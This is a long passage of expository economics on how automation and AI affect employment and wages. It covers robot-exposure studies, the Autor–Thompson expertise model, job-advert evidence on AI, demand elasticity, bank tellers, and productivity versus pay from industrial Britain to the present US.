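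### Counting jobs lost to robots

Robots are easier to study than software because researchers can count them. The industry's trade federation defines an industrial robot as an automatically controlled machine that people can reprogram for several purposes, such as welding, painting and packing. The US had about 0.4 robots per thousand workers in the early 1990s and 1.4 in the late 2000s. Carmakers owned 38% of them.

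Acemoglu and Restrepo (2020), in *Robots and Jobs*, divided the mainland US into 722 commuting zones, which are areas where people live and work. They asked whether employment and pay did worse between 1990 and 2007 in zones whose industries adopted robots.

A carmaker might install robots because its union had won a large pay rise, and the pay rise could itself reduce employment. To separate the effect of robots from causes like this, Acemoglu and Restrepo looked at how many robots each industry added in Denmark, Finland, France, Italy and Sweden, which were ahead of the US in adopting them. Adoption in those countries is unlikely to reflect American labour relations, but it does reflect what robots had become able to do. Acemoglu and Restrepo combined these figures with each American zone's mix of industries in 1970, long before the robots came. If a fifth of a zone's workers made cars,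 and carmakers abroad added 10 robots per thousand workers, the zone's exposure from that industry would be 2 robots per thousand.

They then used this exposure to isolate the part of American robot adoption that came from better technology. One more robot per thousand workers lowered the share of a zone's population in work by 0.39 percentage points and hourly wages by 0.77%, relative to zones without robots. There are about 0.6 workers per person, so one robot per thousand workers is 0.6 robots per thousand people. A loss of 3.9 jobs per thousand people is therefore about six jobs per robot.

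Machinists, assemblers, welders and people who move materials lost the most work. Manufacturing accounted for only about a third of the jobs lost, and many of the others were in construction, shops and personal services, where laid-off workers had spent their wages. No education group gained, not even people with a master's degree or a doctorate. About three-quarters of the additional people out of work had stopped looking for a job, so the unemployment rate would have included only about a quarter of them.

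### Six jobs in town, three in the country

The figures for the US as a whole are lower. One more robot per thousand workers reduces wages by 0.42% and the employment rate by 0.2 percentage points, a loss of about 3.3 jobs per robot and 400,000 in total.

The difference arises because the harm from robots is concentrated near the plants that install them, while the benefits are spread across the country. When a plant in Michigan installs robots, the welders who lose their jobs live nearby, and local diners lose their business. Cars become a little cheaper for buyers in every state, and the extra profit goes to shareholders, most of whom live and spend elsewhere. Some of the comparison zones therefore gain jobs because of Michigan's robots. A comparison between zones counts that gain as part of Michigan's loss, so adding up the local losses would exaggerate the national one.

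The local figure is estimated directly from data, while the national one comes from a model of trade between zones and rests on further assumptions, including that robots cut costs by 30% and each do the work of three people. Acemoglu and Restrepo found that reasonable changes in these numbers made little difference, but they advise more caution about the national result. Extending the data from 2007 to 2014 reduces the national employment loss to 0.15 points but increases the wage loss to 0.67%. Some jobs may have come back as pay in the affected areas fell.

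A more serious worry is that anything else that hurt car towns after 1990 could look like the effect of robots. The car industry's share of employment explains 67% of the differences in exposure between zones, and MIT News' *How many jobs do robots really replace?* names Detroit, Lansing and Saginaw, all in Michigan, as the places that robots affected most. Acemoglu and Restrepo split exposure into carmaking and all other industries and found similar effects from each, though the estimate for other industries is less precise. Zones with high exposure had also not been doing worse than others between 1970 and 1990. These checks reduce the worry but can't remove it, because no other industry installed enough robots to provide an equally strong test.

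### Where robots did not reduce total employment

In a 2018 paper, Georg Graetz and Guy Michaels compared industries in 17 countries between 1993 and 2007 and found that robots raised productivity and wages without noticeably reducing total employment, although less-skilled workers did a smaller share of the work. They used the same robot counts as Acemoglu and Restrepo, whose results were less favourable. Part of the disagreement may arise because a study of industries leaves out the effect on local businesses, such as diners, that depend on factory workers' spending. Wages can also rise for the workers who remain in an industry while those who left earn less elsewhere.

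That explanation does not work for Germany. Wolfgang Dauth and co-authors studied local labour markets there, much as Acemoglu and Restrepo had, and found that robots reduced manufacturing employment between 1994 and 2014, but new jobs in business services kept total local employment unchanged. Factories shrank mostly by hiring fewer young people rather than dismissing staff.

Robots did less harm to workers in Germany than in the US, even though Germany had far more robots per worker. German carmakers export much of what they make, which could have let them sell the extra output without cutting as many jobs. Strong unions and works councils may also have accepted slower pay growth in exchange for job security.

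The studies' headline findings differ, but in all of them factory workers with less education lost ground. The results differ on whether other employers expanded enough to offset those losses. Nothing in the task model implies that this productivity effect should be the same everywhere.

### Firms that automate and hire

Most studies of individual firms find that those that install robots then grow in sales and staff relative to their competitors. This seems at first to contradict the evidence that robots displace workers, and supporters of automation can reasonably ask where those workers are.

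Many of the workers who lost ground to robots worked for firms that hadn't bought any. Suppose an industry has two firms, each with 100 workers making 1,000 windows a year. The first buys robots and now needs 6 workers for every 100 windows instead of 10. It cuts its price and sells 1,800 windows. Some of the extra 800 go to new customers, but most go to people who used to buy from its rival.

| | Workers before | Windows after | Workers after |
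|---|---|---|---|
| Firm with robots | 100 | 1,800 | 108 |
| Firm without robots | 100 | 400 | 40 |
| Both | 200 | 2,200 | 148 |

The firm with robots has hired eight people, but the industry has lost 52 jobs. A researcher who compares the two firms will find that the one with robots did much better, but it did so partly by taking its rival's business. Restrepo concludes more generally that the task model predicts growth at firms that automate, and that this growth is not evidence about total employment. Firms that buy robots may also have been about to grow anyway.

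Brown's *A new study measures the actual impact of robots on jobs* reports that Acemoglu and co-authors found French manufacturers became more productive and more profitable after adding robots, while employment across their industries fell. The invented industry would have kept all its workers if total sales had risen enough, so the French result depends on how much more people bought when prices dropped.

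### Imports, unions, minimum wages and graduates

Automation was one of several changes that less-educated workers faced after 1980. Chinese factories began to export on a huge scale, American unions lost members, the federal minimum wage lost value in the 1980s, and the supply of college graduates changed. Each of these other changes could have widened the pay gap without automation.

Imports are the easiest to separate from robots because, in Acemoglu and Restrepo's data, the industries that adopted robots were not generally the ones that faced the most Chinese competition. The estimated effect of robots hardly changes after accounting for imports. Imports lowered the local employment rate by about 1 percentage point in this period, roughly 2.5 times as much as robots did. The 2022 paper likewise found that, for the 500 groups, the link between lost tasks and lower pay remained after accounting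 for Chinese imports and work sent abroad.

Accounting for the supply of graduates strengthens the evidence that automation lowered the relative pay of workers without a degree. As more Americans went to college, these workers became scarcer, which should have raised their relative pay, but it fell. Once Acemoglu and colleagues allow for this change in supply, automation has to explain both the fall and the absence of the expected rise. Skill-biased technological change adds little. Differences between education levels and sexes that the task measures miss, together with shifts between industries, account for only 4–6% of the differences in wage growth. Losing tasks to automation is also associated with lower pay among graduates and non-graduates separately, so the result doesn't only reflect differences between the two groups.

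Unions and minimum wages are harder to rule out as causes. Acemoglu and Restrepo's 2022 estimates held up when they controlled for both, but such controls work well only when the causes are separate, and here they may not be. High union wages give firms a reason to buy robots, and unions weaken when robots replace their members. If a welder's pay falls after a plant automates and the union local closes, there may be no correct way to split the loss between the two causes.

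Middle-paid jobs shrank across Western Europe as well as in the US, despite very different unions and minimum wages, so it is hard to blame American institutions for the change in the kinds of jobs people do. Institutions may have mattered more for pay. Restrepo notes that some of these trends appeared in other rich countries but were most pronounced in the US. If the machines were much the same everywhere, wage-setting rules may have had a lot to do with how far displaced workers fell behind.

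## Why automation raised pay in some jobs and lowered it in others

In 1980 the US had 1.62 million bookkeepers and accounting clerks, who earned about $13.07 an hour in inflation-adjusted dollars. By 2018 their number had fallen to 1.11 million and their pay had risen to $18.17. Over the same period, the number of stock and inventory clerks rose from 0.54 million to 1.48 million, while their pay fell from $14.30 to $12.43.

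Computers transformed the work of both accounting clerks and inventory clerks. Accounting clerks used to record transactions, reconcile bank statements and compile tables by hand. Inventory clerks used to compute prices, compile inventories and check stock against specifications. All of these tasks are routine, so the task model does not obviously explain why the two groups fared so differently. More generally, employment shrank in occupations full of routine work, but pay in them did not consistently fall.

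In *Expertise* (2025), Autor and Thompson attribute the difference in pay to the tasks that workers still did after computers took over others. Software kept the ledgers, so accounting clerks spent more of their time solving problems and making decisions that required specialised knowledge. When software took over tracking stock, inventory clerks were left mostly with counting, shelving and weighing it.

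### The hardest remaining task decides who can apply

Autor and Thompson's model adds two assumptions to the task model. The first is that expertise is a barrier to entry as well as a source of pay. They rank tasks by difficulty and assume that each worker can do every task up to a certain level and none above it. An accountant can therefore compete for a shelf-stacker's job, but not the reverse. The lowest-ranked tasks are generic ones, such as boxing light items or greeting customers, which almost any adult can do without training. Autor and Thompson assume that machines never take these over.

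The second assumption is that tasks come in bundles, so whoever holds a job must do everything in it that a machine doesn't do. In the standard task model, a firm can instead give each task to whoever does it most cheaply. Autor and Thompson's example of a task that is hard to hand over is the travel expense claim, which professionals end up filing themselves because only the traveller knows what each expense was for.

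Suppose a warehouse job consists of pricing stock, which takes a year's training, and stacking boxes. The town has 20 people with the training and 200 without it. The job pays $20 an hour, compared with $14 for work that needs no training. Then software starts to set the prices. All 220 people can now do the job, and competition among them lowers the pay to about $14, like other untrained work. Warehouses hire more people because each one costs less.

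At the firm with ten bookkeepers, software takes over the data entry that filled half their week, but they still have to find out why accounts don't balance. Untrained people in town still can't do that, so the software doesn't open the job to anyone new. Each bookkeeper can look after twice as many accounts and, if clients want the extra work, is worth more to the firm. Bookkeepers' pay has risen, while their employment has fallen behind employment at the warehouses.

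The model therefore predicts that, relative to the rest of the economy, an occupation that loses its expert tasks will have falling pay and rising employment, and one that loses its easy tasks will have rising pay and falling employment. In the formal model, employment in an occupation that becomes more expert stays constant and falls only in comparison with others, so the model alone doesn't explain why half a million bookkeeping clerks' jobs disappeared. Some firms probably employed clerks who did little except enter figures, and those clerks would have lost their jobs to software, but the model leaves them out because it assumes that everyone in an occupation does all of its tasks.

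### What if clients don't want more bookkeeping?

Autor and Thompson also assume that when an occupation's output gets cheaper, customers buy so much more of it that their total spending on it rises. If software lets ten bookkeepers do twice as much work, their fee has to fall until clients want twice as much. If a 29% cut is enough, each bookkeeper brings in 42% more than before, ignoring the cost of the software. If it takes a 75% cut, each brings in half as much, and some will leave the occupation.

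They concede that this second case could explain what happened to the accounting clerks. Software may have made clerks so productive that fewer of them could do all the work customers wanted, with no shortage of expertise involved. This explains the lost jobs more directly than their own model does, but it explains the pay rise less well, since falling demand for a group's work normally lowers its pay. It can explain both only if the least skilled clerks were the ones who left, which would raise average pay even if nobody got a raise.

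Autor and Thompson tried to separate changes in who does a job from changes in what the same sort of worker earns. Their results suggest that both affected pay, but the estimates are too imprecise to show how much each contributed. The fall in average pay for inventory clerks may also partly reflect a change in who does the job. A shop assistant on $12 an hour who becomes an inventory clerk on $12.43 has gained, even though average pay in the occupation has fallen.

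In the model, pay in an occupation keeps rising as machines take over harder and harder tasks, because its workers get more done. Pay drops suddenly when machines take over the last expert task. Employment jumps at the same moment and then slowly declines. Several decades of rising pay are therefore no evidence that an occupation is safe from automation, and may even be the lead-up to the drop.

### Measuring expertise by the rarity of words

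Testing the model requires a measure of how much expertise each task takes that isn't based on pay, because pay is what the model is meant to explain. Autor and Thompson use the vocabulary of job descriptions. Specialists have short words for ideas that outsiders rarely discuss. Two economists who meet at a conference will talk about "elasticity", for example, but if they meet on a plane, they will use longer, everyday phrases until they discover that they share a profession. An uncommon word that belongs to one field is therefore a sign of specialised work.

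Autor and Thompson take word scores from an index of 140,000 English words, compiled from 60,000 samples of texts that American students read. The score depends on how often a word appears, weighted by how evenly it is spread across subjects, and rises by 10 points for each tenfold increase in this weighted frequency. "Color" scores 61.0 and "luminance" 30.5, so "luminance" is roughly a thousand times rarer by this measure. "Pernicious" is also rare, but it appears in law, medicine and literature, so it is a weaker sign of expertise than "elasticity". Autor and Thompson reverse the scale so that rarer words score higher. They then average the word scores in each task, and the task scores in each occupation.

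The method misjudges some tasks. Physicists devise procedures for testing materials, but the catalogue describes this in common words, so the task gets a low score. The word "mop" is rare in textbooks, so cleaning is rated as more expert than it is. Autor and Thompson reduce such errors with a list of 3,000 words that nine- and ten-year-olds know. Managers' scores remain a problem because their job descriptions are full of phrases like "prepare plans". Within management, the occupations with higher scores tend to pay slightly less.

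In general, though, the scores track pay well. They are given in standard deviations, which measure how widely occupations are spread around the average. Electricians score 0.9 standard deviations above the 1980 average and proofreaders 0.4 below it. A score one standard deviation higher went with about 18% higher pay in 1980 and 36% in 2018. The link is weaker but still clear when Autor and Thompson compare occupations whose workers have similar schooling.

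Autor and Thompson then compared the Labor Department's 1977 catalogue of occupations with the 2018 edition of its successor, O*NET, to find which tasks had been added or removed. The two catalogues describe the same work in different words, so an OpenAI model converted each task description into a list of 1,536 numbers, with similar numbers for descriptions with similar meanings. A 1977 task with no close match in 2018 counted as removed, and a 2018 task with no close match in 1977 counted as added. Autor and Thompson set the threshold for a close match by checking 600 proposed matches by hand.

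By this measure, proofreaders lost easy tasks and dispatchers lost difficult ones. File clerks lost the task of operating a keypunch (a machine that recorded data as holes in cards) and gained the task of entering data into computers. Many people would call that the same task with a better machine, so the method probably counts some changes of tool as changes of task.

### The record of 303 occupations

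The two groups of clerks turn out to be typical. Autor and Thompson compared changes in 303 occupations between 1980 and 2018, allowing for differences between 12 broad kinds of work:

| Change in the occupation | Pay | Employment |
|---|---|---|
| Its tasks become more expert, by a tenth of a standard deviation | +1.8% | −5% |
| It has 10% more tasks | +3.3% | +14% |

Each row shows the effect of one change with the other held constant. Adding tasks to an occupation raises both pay and employment, as higher demand for its work would. When the work requires more expertise, pay rises but employment falls, because fewer people can do it. The wage result holds for both removed tasks and new tasks. The evidence on employment comes mostly from removed tasks, because the estimates for new tasks are imprecise.

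The effects go in the predicted directions, but they are small. Clerical and administrative jobs gained more expertise than any other broad group, but only by about an eighth of a standard deviation over 38 years. Based on the estimates in the table, that would raise pay by about 2%, whereas clerical pay rose by about 15%. Changes in expertise alone account for less than 4% of the differences in wage growth between occupations. Errors in measuring expertise make its effect look smaller than it is, and bookkeepers may have gained far more expertise than clerical workers in general. Still, expertise is unlikely to explain most of the bookkeepers' 39% pay rise.

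Some other change could have affected both the tasks and the pay in an occupation. To deal with this, Autor and Thompson predicted each occupation's change in expertise from its 1977 tasks alone. They had GPT-4.1 identify the routine tasks, which made up half of the 1977 total and two-thirds of those that later disappeared. Then they calculated how much expertise each job would have required without them. Pay rose where this calculation predicted a gain in expertise and fell by a similar amount where it predicted a loss. Occupations divided almost evenly between the two groups, which helps explain why earlier researchers found no consistent effect of routine automation on pay.

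Employment in this test followed the prediction only after Autor and Thompson left out four occupations that had shrunk drastically: telephone operators, office machine operators, and two groups of machine operators in metalworking and textiles. With those four included, the estimated effect is close to zero. One reason to leave them out is that the model assumes every job contains some tasks machines can't do, and telephone operators had hardly any. But people who expect AI to cause mass job loss think many more occupations will turn out like telephone operators, so the exclusion removes the cases that matter most to their argument.

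### AI as a novice's tool and an expert's tool

In early experiments with language models, the least skilled people gained the most. Steele and Cruz (2026), in *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI*, describe two from 2023. Shakked Noy and Whitney Zhang gave ChatGPT to a random subset of 453 marketers and grant writers. Those who had it wrote faster and better, and weaker writers improved the most. Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond studied 5,000 workers in a call centre, where AI suggested what to tell customers. Workers with the suggestions resolved 14% more problems an hour, and the less skilled again gained more.

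The tools in both experiments are several generations old, so the size of the gains is mainly of historical interest. The pattern fits the expertise model. If software gives a new call-centre worker the answers a veteran would have given, the veteran's knowledge becomes less scarce, and the employer has less reason to pay extra for it. The experiments measured output, not later changes in pay or staffing. If each worker resolves 14% more problems an hour, the same number of problems takes 12% fewer hours, and customers are unlikely to have more problems because the help has improved.

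Bouke Klein Teeselink, an economist at King's College London, expects experts to gain more from AI. He told Singh (2026), in *Bouke Klein Teeselink on AI, Automation, & the Future of Work*, that high earners adopt the newest tools first and know best how to use them. Among academics, he thinks mostly a few people at leading British and American universities have sped up their research substantially. This is his impression rather than an experimental result, but it points to a limitation of the 2023 writing study, which assigned the tool at random. Outside a study, people choose whether to use AI and often pay for it, and those who do may already be ahead.

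AI has also moved from suggesting replies, which help novices directly, to writing complete programs, which somebody still has to check for correctness and security. Novices usually can't do that. Klein Teeselink says he no longer writes code and only checks what AI has written, so he may not need a research assistant for coding any more. In his case, AI has made the expert more productive by doing the novice's job.

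### Job adverts in 39 countries

Klein Teeselink and Daniel Carey applied the distinction between easy and expert tasks to AI. They analysed hundreds of millions of job adverts posted in 39 countries before and after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. According to King's College London's *Study identifies key elements which determine impact of AI on jobs* (2026), adverts fell by 6.1% on average in occupations with many tasks that AI could automate, such as basic administration and data entry.

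Pay depended on which tasks AI could do. Wages rose where it could do the less skilled part of a job. For example, a human resources specialist can hand the paperwork to AI and concentrate on difficult staff disputes. Wages fell where AI could do the most specialised part, as can happen to junior software engineers. Klein Teeselink told Singh that the comparison is between jobs with the same number of exposed tasks, so the difference isn't simply due to AI being able to do more of one job than of the other.

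This is the best evidence so far that the history of the two groups of clerks applies to AI, but the effect is modest. Steele and Cruz report "slightly higher wages" over two and a half years for jobs whose easier tasks were exposed. Job adverts show only what employers offer new staff, and exposure means only that AI could do a task, whether or not firms were using it.

The fall in adverts is harder to interpret than the change in wages. It was larger in countries with strict employment protection, where employers may find it difficult to dismiss staff. Klein Teeselink and Carey think that firms there are hiring less because they don't know whether they will still need a new worker in a few years. If so, part of the 6.1% fall reflects what employers expect from AI rather than what it can already do, and hiring could recover if those expectations prove wrong. Adverts fell less in countries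 with good digital infrastructure.

### High-skill jobs have more expertise to lose

In the expertise model, whether automation helps or harms workers depends on how much expertise the automated tasks take compared with the rest of their job, not on how skilled the job is overall. Writing routine code may be the most difficult thing a junior software engineer does, while for a senior engineer it takes time away from harder work such as design and review. The same AI model can therefore lower the junior's pay and raise the senior's. Freund and Mann (2025) also conclude that exposure to AI need not mean lower pay. In their analysis, workers suited to coordination tasks stay in their occupation and earn more, because AI leaves them with the part of the work they are best at.

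However, automation can lower highly paid workers' pay by more, because more of that pay is a premium for expertise. A lawyer's pay consists largely of this premium, while a cleaner earns little more than other people without specialised training. Language models also work mainly on the kinds of tasks that professionals do. In an earlier UK study by Klein Teeselink, summarised in King's College London's *New study reveals early impact of AI on job market in UK* (2025), employment and wages declined most in high-paying firms and professional occupations, and lower-paid sectors were largely unaffected.

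Mid-skilled workers could benefit if AI reduced the expertise that top jobs require. In an earlier Noema essay, *AI Could Actually Help Rebuild The Middle Class*, Autor argues that AI could let workers with some basic training make decisions now reserved for doctors, lawyers and other elite experts. In the model, this would make many more people eligible for well-paid work but reduce what existing experts earn from it, so nurses could gain while doctors lose.

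Automation could raise or lower translators' pay. Like the inventory clerks, they have lost their expert task to software. But Klein Teeselink expects the volume of translation to grow enormously and thinks many translators will move to checking whether a text suits its audience, for example whether an advert would offend Hungarians. That takes at least as much expertise as translating. If clients will pay for the check, translators will resemble the accounting clerks, with fewer people qualified for the work that remains. But the checking work will disappear too if clients decide that the AI's version is good enough. Autor and Thompson accept in *Beyond Job Displacement* (2026) that it is very difficult to know which occupations will thrive.

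So far AI fits badly with the prediction that less experienced people find it easier to enter a job when machines take over its expert part. In Klein Teeselink's UK study, firms exposed to AI cut junior staff in particular, and American payroll data show a similar fall among young workers. One possible reason is that the model takes the supply of experts as given, whereas firms produce experts by employing beginners, who do tedious work for modest pay and learn the profession as they go. If AI does the tedious work, an employer saves money by not hiring beginners, but ten years later there will be fewer people who can check what the AI has done, and those who can may be very well paid.

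## When higher productivity leads to more jobs and higher pay

If software doubles what a bookkeeper can do, some bookkeepers will lose their jobs unless clients want about twice as much bookkeeping. Economists measure how customers respond to lower prices with the demand elasticity, the percentage by which purchases rise when the price falls by 1%. If a 1% cut in the price of a haircut leads people to buy 0.5% more haircuts, the elasticity is 0.5.

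Take an industry whose only cost is labour, where competition holds the price down to that cost and the hourly wage stays the same. If each worker produces twice as much, the price halves. The industry then needs half as many workers per unit but sells more units. Sales grow in line with productivity raised to the power of the elasticity, and dividing sales by productivity gives the number of workers:

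employment = constant × productivity^(demand elasticity − 1)

| Demand elasticity | Employment if productivity doubles | Employment if productivity rises tenfold |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −50% | −90% |
| 0.5 | −29% | −68% |
| 1 | no change | no change |
| 1.5 | +41% | +216% |

The last column is Amodei's case, in which machines do 90% of a job and each worker does ten times as much of the remaining 10%.

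The formula overstates how much higher productivity lowers prices, because labour is rarely the only cost. If wages make up 30% of the price, doubling productivity cuts the price by only 15%. With an elasticity of 1.5, sales then rise by about 28% and employment falls by 36%. The elasticity would have to exceed 4 to prevent job losses. This is part of the problem with supermarket kiosks, because cashiers' pay is such a small part of the price of groceries that customers would hardly notice the saving even if the shop passed all of it on.

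### Cloth, steel and cars

James Bessen, an economist at Boston University, used up to two centuries of American data to study how demand changed in three industries. Over the nineteenth century, machines took over 98% of the labour in weaving a yard of cloth, yet the US had four times as many factory weavers in 1900 as in 1830. The population grew about sixfold, which accounted for part of the extra demand. In 1958, American mills that wove cotton and synthetic cloth employed more than 300,000 production workers, and steelmakers employed more than 500,000. By 2011 those numbers had fallen to about 16,000 and 100,000. Carmaking also added jobs for decades before it began to lose them.

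Productivity rose both in the decades when employment grew and in those when it fell, so it can't explain the reversal by itself. Bessen argues that demand became saturated. In 1810 cloth was so expensive that people bought it only for the uses they valued most. Each price cut made many more uses worthwhile, such as a second shirt or a pair of curtains. By the middle of the twentieth century most people had full wardrobes, and further price cuts increased sales very little. The price elasticity of demand had fallen from well above 1 to close to zero.

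Imports later took many textile and steel jobs, though employment in both industries had begun to fall before foreign producers had much of the American market. Bessen's theory is also easier to apply to the past than to the present, because nobody knows how close demand for an occupation's work is to saturation until prices have fallen. Cheaper legal advice might attract many new buyers, since many people who could use a lawyer go without one because of the cost. Demand for accounting might grow less, because very few companies need more than one set of accounts.

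An industry that sheds workers can still create jobs elsewhere. Autor and Salomons (2018) compared industries across rich countries from 1970 onwards and found that employment fell in those where productivity rose fastest. These losses were more than made up for as industries that bought their products expanded and richer consumers spent more on other things. The labour share also fell in the industries with the fastest productivity growth, but the rest of the economy did not make up for that fall.

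### Cash machines and bank tellers

Optimists about automation often cite bank tellers. Banks in the US began installing cash machines in 1969, and the machines were widespread by the 1980s. The trade association CCIA, citing Bessen, reports that the number of tellers grew from around 500,000 in the 1980s to nearly 600,000 in 2010, while banks installed about 400,000 machines. Many people had expected the occupation to disappear, because handing out cash was a large part of a teller's job.

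Schickling (2026), chief economist at the investment company Vanguard, gives the usual explanation. Each branch needed fewer tellers, so branches became cheaper to run and banks opened more of them. In Bessen's figures, the average urban branch went from about 20 tellers in 1988 to about 13 in 2004, while the number of urban branches rose by more than 40%. Tellers spent less time counting out cash and more time selling loans and credit cards and helping customers with unusual problems.

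Cheaper branches do not fully explain the growth in bank teller jobs. A 35% cut in tellers per branch and a 43% rise in branches would leave about 7% fewer tellers in urban branches, so the extra branches roughly offset the loss but did not create growth by themselves. Banks also opened more branches because states and the federal government had relaxed their limits on branching in the same period. Total US employment grew by about 40% between 1980 and 2010, so tellers became a smaller share of the workforce even as their numbers rose.

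The number of bank tellers fell sharply after 2010. Burning Glass Institute's *The Case of the Vanishing Teller* counts just over 340,000 teller jobs, nearly 30% fewer than in 2010, and says that job adverts have dropped by almost two-thirds. That implies roughly 485,000 tellers in 2010, far below the CCIA's figure, so the two counts clearly don't cover the same jobs. The decline was mostly due to mobile banking. According to the Richmond Fed, many depositors realised they didn't need a bank nearby once they had online and mobile banking, and branch closures spiked, especially at large banks.

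Cash machines took over one of the tellers' tasks and made branches cheaper to run, which helped the tellers who remained. Mobile banking removed customers' reason to visit a branch instead of making branches cheaper to run, so tellers did not benefit. An AI system that drafts contracts for lawyers could affect them as cash machines affected tellers, while one that clients consult instead of a lawyer could have the same effect as mobile banking.

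### Sixty years in which British pay lagged behind output

Higher productivity can also leave pay behind for a long time. Robert Allen, an economic historian, compared output per worker with real wages in industrial Britain in a 2009 article:

| Period | Output per worker | Real wage |
|---|---|---|
| 1780–1840 | +46% | +12% |
| 1840–1900 | +90% | +123% |

Allen called the first period "Engels' pause" after Friedrich Engels, who described the misery of English factory workers in 1845, just as the pause was ending. In Allen's account, the new machines raised the demand for capital and Britain did not save enough to meet it, so the profit rate doubled and profits took a growing share of income. Capital owners reinvested much of their profits, and by mid-century there was enough capital per worker for wages to catch up.

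This resembles the difference between a fixed and an unlimited supply of machines in the task model. *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024) describes a similar race between automation and capital accumulation for advanced AI. In its model, wages keep growing if capital accumulates fast enough relative to automation, but collapse and then stagnate if automation gets too far ahead.

Critics object mainly to Allen's use of prices. Gregory Clark built a different cost-of-living index, and real wages measured with it rose noticeably faster. Nicholas Crafts accepted that workers' purchasing power grew more slowly than output per worker, but found that labour's share of income had changed little.

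Both of Crafts's findings can be true because workers spent most of their pay on things they did not make. Suppose a mill worker's pay rises by 10% while the price of cloth falls by 20% and the price of food rises by 15%. Measured in cloth, the mill owner now pays 37.5% more for labour. But if the worker spends two-thirds of that pay on food and the rest on cloth, it buys only about 6% more. Most of the difference has gone to people who buy cloth and some to food sellers, not to the mill owner.

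Crafts's argument weakens the claim that mill owners took the gains, but not the claim that workers waited a long time for much improvement. Even if Crafts is right, a weaver born in 1780 would have spent a whole working life in the pause.

### American productivity and pay since 1980

The debate over American pay involves the same argument about prices. The Economic Policy Institute, a left-leaning think tank, calculates that productivity rose about 62% between 1979 and 2020, while a typical worker's hourly pay, including benefits, rose about 17.5%. In the three decades before 1979, the two had grown at similar rates.

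"Typical" here means workers who don't supervise others, about four-fifths of the private workforce. The economist Martin Feldstein argued in 2008 that such comparisons mix unlike things. He used the average pay of all workers and adjusted it for the prices of what American businesses produce, which have risen more slowly than consumer prices. Measured this way, pay had kept up with productivity fairly well.

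The gap therefore has several parts. If the best-paid workers get the largest raises, average pay rises faster than typical pay. If rents and medical bills rise faster than the prices of software and machinery, workers' purchasing power grows more slowly than what they cost their employers. Only the rest of the gap is a fall in the labour share. Feldstein's choices are right for testing whether employers pay workers what they produce, and the institute's for testing whether growth has made most workers much better off.

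Anna Stansbury and Lawrence Summers examined whether faster productivity growth still raises typical workers' pay. In data for 1973 to 2016, each extra percentage point of productivity growth went with 0.7 to 1 extra points of growth in median pay, and 0.4 to 0.7 points in the pay of non-supervisory workers. They concluded that productivity was still pushing typical pay up while other forces pushed it down. If they are right, slower automation would not have closed the gap between productivity and typical pay, and it might have left typical workers poorer.

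According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026), output per hour in American businesses outside farming rose by 2.4% in the year to the third quarter of 2026. Hourly pay including benefits rose by 4.2%, but by only 0.7% after consumer price inflation. The labour share fell to 52.7%, the lowest since the series began in 1947.

### Can a falling labour share raise wages?

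Autor and Kausik (2026), in *Resolving the automation paradox*, argue that a record low in the labour share has more often been good news for pay than bad. They start from the task model's equation, in which the average wage equals the labour share multiplied by output per hour.

They prove that, in a competitive economy where doubling all inputs doubles output, the labour share that gives the highest wage depends only on capital per hour worked. When machines are scarce, automating too many tasks lowers wages because each task gets very little equipment. When machines are plentiful and workers are scarce, wages rise if machines take on more tasks and people do the rest.

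Autor and Kausik then fitted a standard production function to data from the US, Japan and ten European countries. In all twelve, the labour share was above the level that would maximise wages. For the US, a 1% fall in the labour share would raise the average wage by 2.4%. For example, if an hour's work produces $100 and the labour share is 60%, the worker earns $60. If the share falls by 1%, to 59.4%, and output rises by 3.4%, the worker earns about $61.40.

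Autor and Kausik estimate that the American labour share's fall of about 0.1% a year between 1954 and 2019 added roughly a quarter of a percentage point a year to wage growth, or 16% of the total. Better technology and more capital per worker account for most of the rest. In the other eleven countries, the labour share rose slightly between 1995 and 2021, which they estimate reduced wage growth by about 6%.

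Acemoglu and Restrepo, who make the displacement argument, also accept that automation can raise wages while it lowers the labour share. The dispute is about the size of the productivity effect. In the earlier example, machines took over three of the 60 tasks that workers did, and labour's share fell by about 5%. Autor and Kausik's estimate implies that such a fall would raise output by about 17%, even with no extra capital. In the task model, the same automation raises output by about 1% if machines cost 30% less than workers, and by about 7% if they cost 90% less.

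So the estimate of 17% is more than twice the task model's figure even for the cheaper machines, and there is a reason to doubt it. In Autor and Kausik's formula, all techniques are equally productive, whatever their labour share, when there is one dollar of capital per hour worked. American workers have a few hundred dollars of capital per hour, far above that reference point, so the formula makes techniques that rely more on capital more productive. With a reference point of $1,000 per hour, it would make them less productive, and a lower labour share would reduce wages. The theory gives no reason to choose one dollar. The proof that a best labour share exists doesn't depend on this choice, but the conclusion that all twelve countries are above that share does.

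Autor and Kausik note further limits to their result. The wage in it is an average, so inequality may grow and pay may fall in some sectors. They also assume that competition is working. If the labour share falls because firms have gained the power to charge more, they would expect wages to fall too. American non-financial corporations' profits per unit of output rose by 18.7% in the year to the third quarter of 2026, but that figure alone doesn't establish whether better machines or higher margins were responsible.

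### How much time AI saves, and who benefits

Every quarter, Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming ask a national sample of Americans how many more hours they would have needed for last week's work without generative AI. FRED's *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Time Savings* (2026), a data series from the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, shows that the time saved rose from 1.4% of all work hours at the end of 2024 to 2.2% in spring 2026, averaged over all workers, including those who don't use AI. FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?* reports that 39.2% of workers had used generative AI in the previous week, and that it assisted with 6.3% of all work hours. Together, these figures mean that work taking an hour with AI would have taken about 80 minutes without it.

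Respondents estimate the savings themselves, so the figures may be far off. Saved time also raises output only if people use it to produce something. An employee who uses AI to finish a report an hour early and then goes home benefits without any gain to the firm.

Little of the productivity gain from chatbots seems to have reached users' pay so far. In Denmark, *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2025) found that workers with chatbots saved about 3% of their time, but that little of this gain was passed on in wages. In the United States, by contrast, *The (Short-Term) Effects of Large Language Models on Unemployment and Earnings* (Chen, Kane and colleagues, 2025) found that earnings rose in occupations highly exposed to AI after ChatGPT's release, while unemployment did not change.

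When higher productivity raises workers' pay only slightly, employers aren't necessarily keeping the money. If every accountant has the same tool, none of them can demand extra pay for using it, and competition between firms should eventually turn the saved time into lower fees. Clients would then benefit, and everybody's real wage would rise slightly instead of accountants' wages rising a lot. If firms don't compete much, they would keep the gain as profit.

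### AI in the productivity statistics

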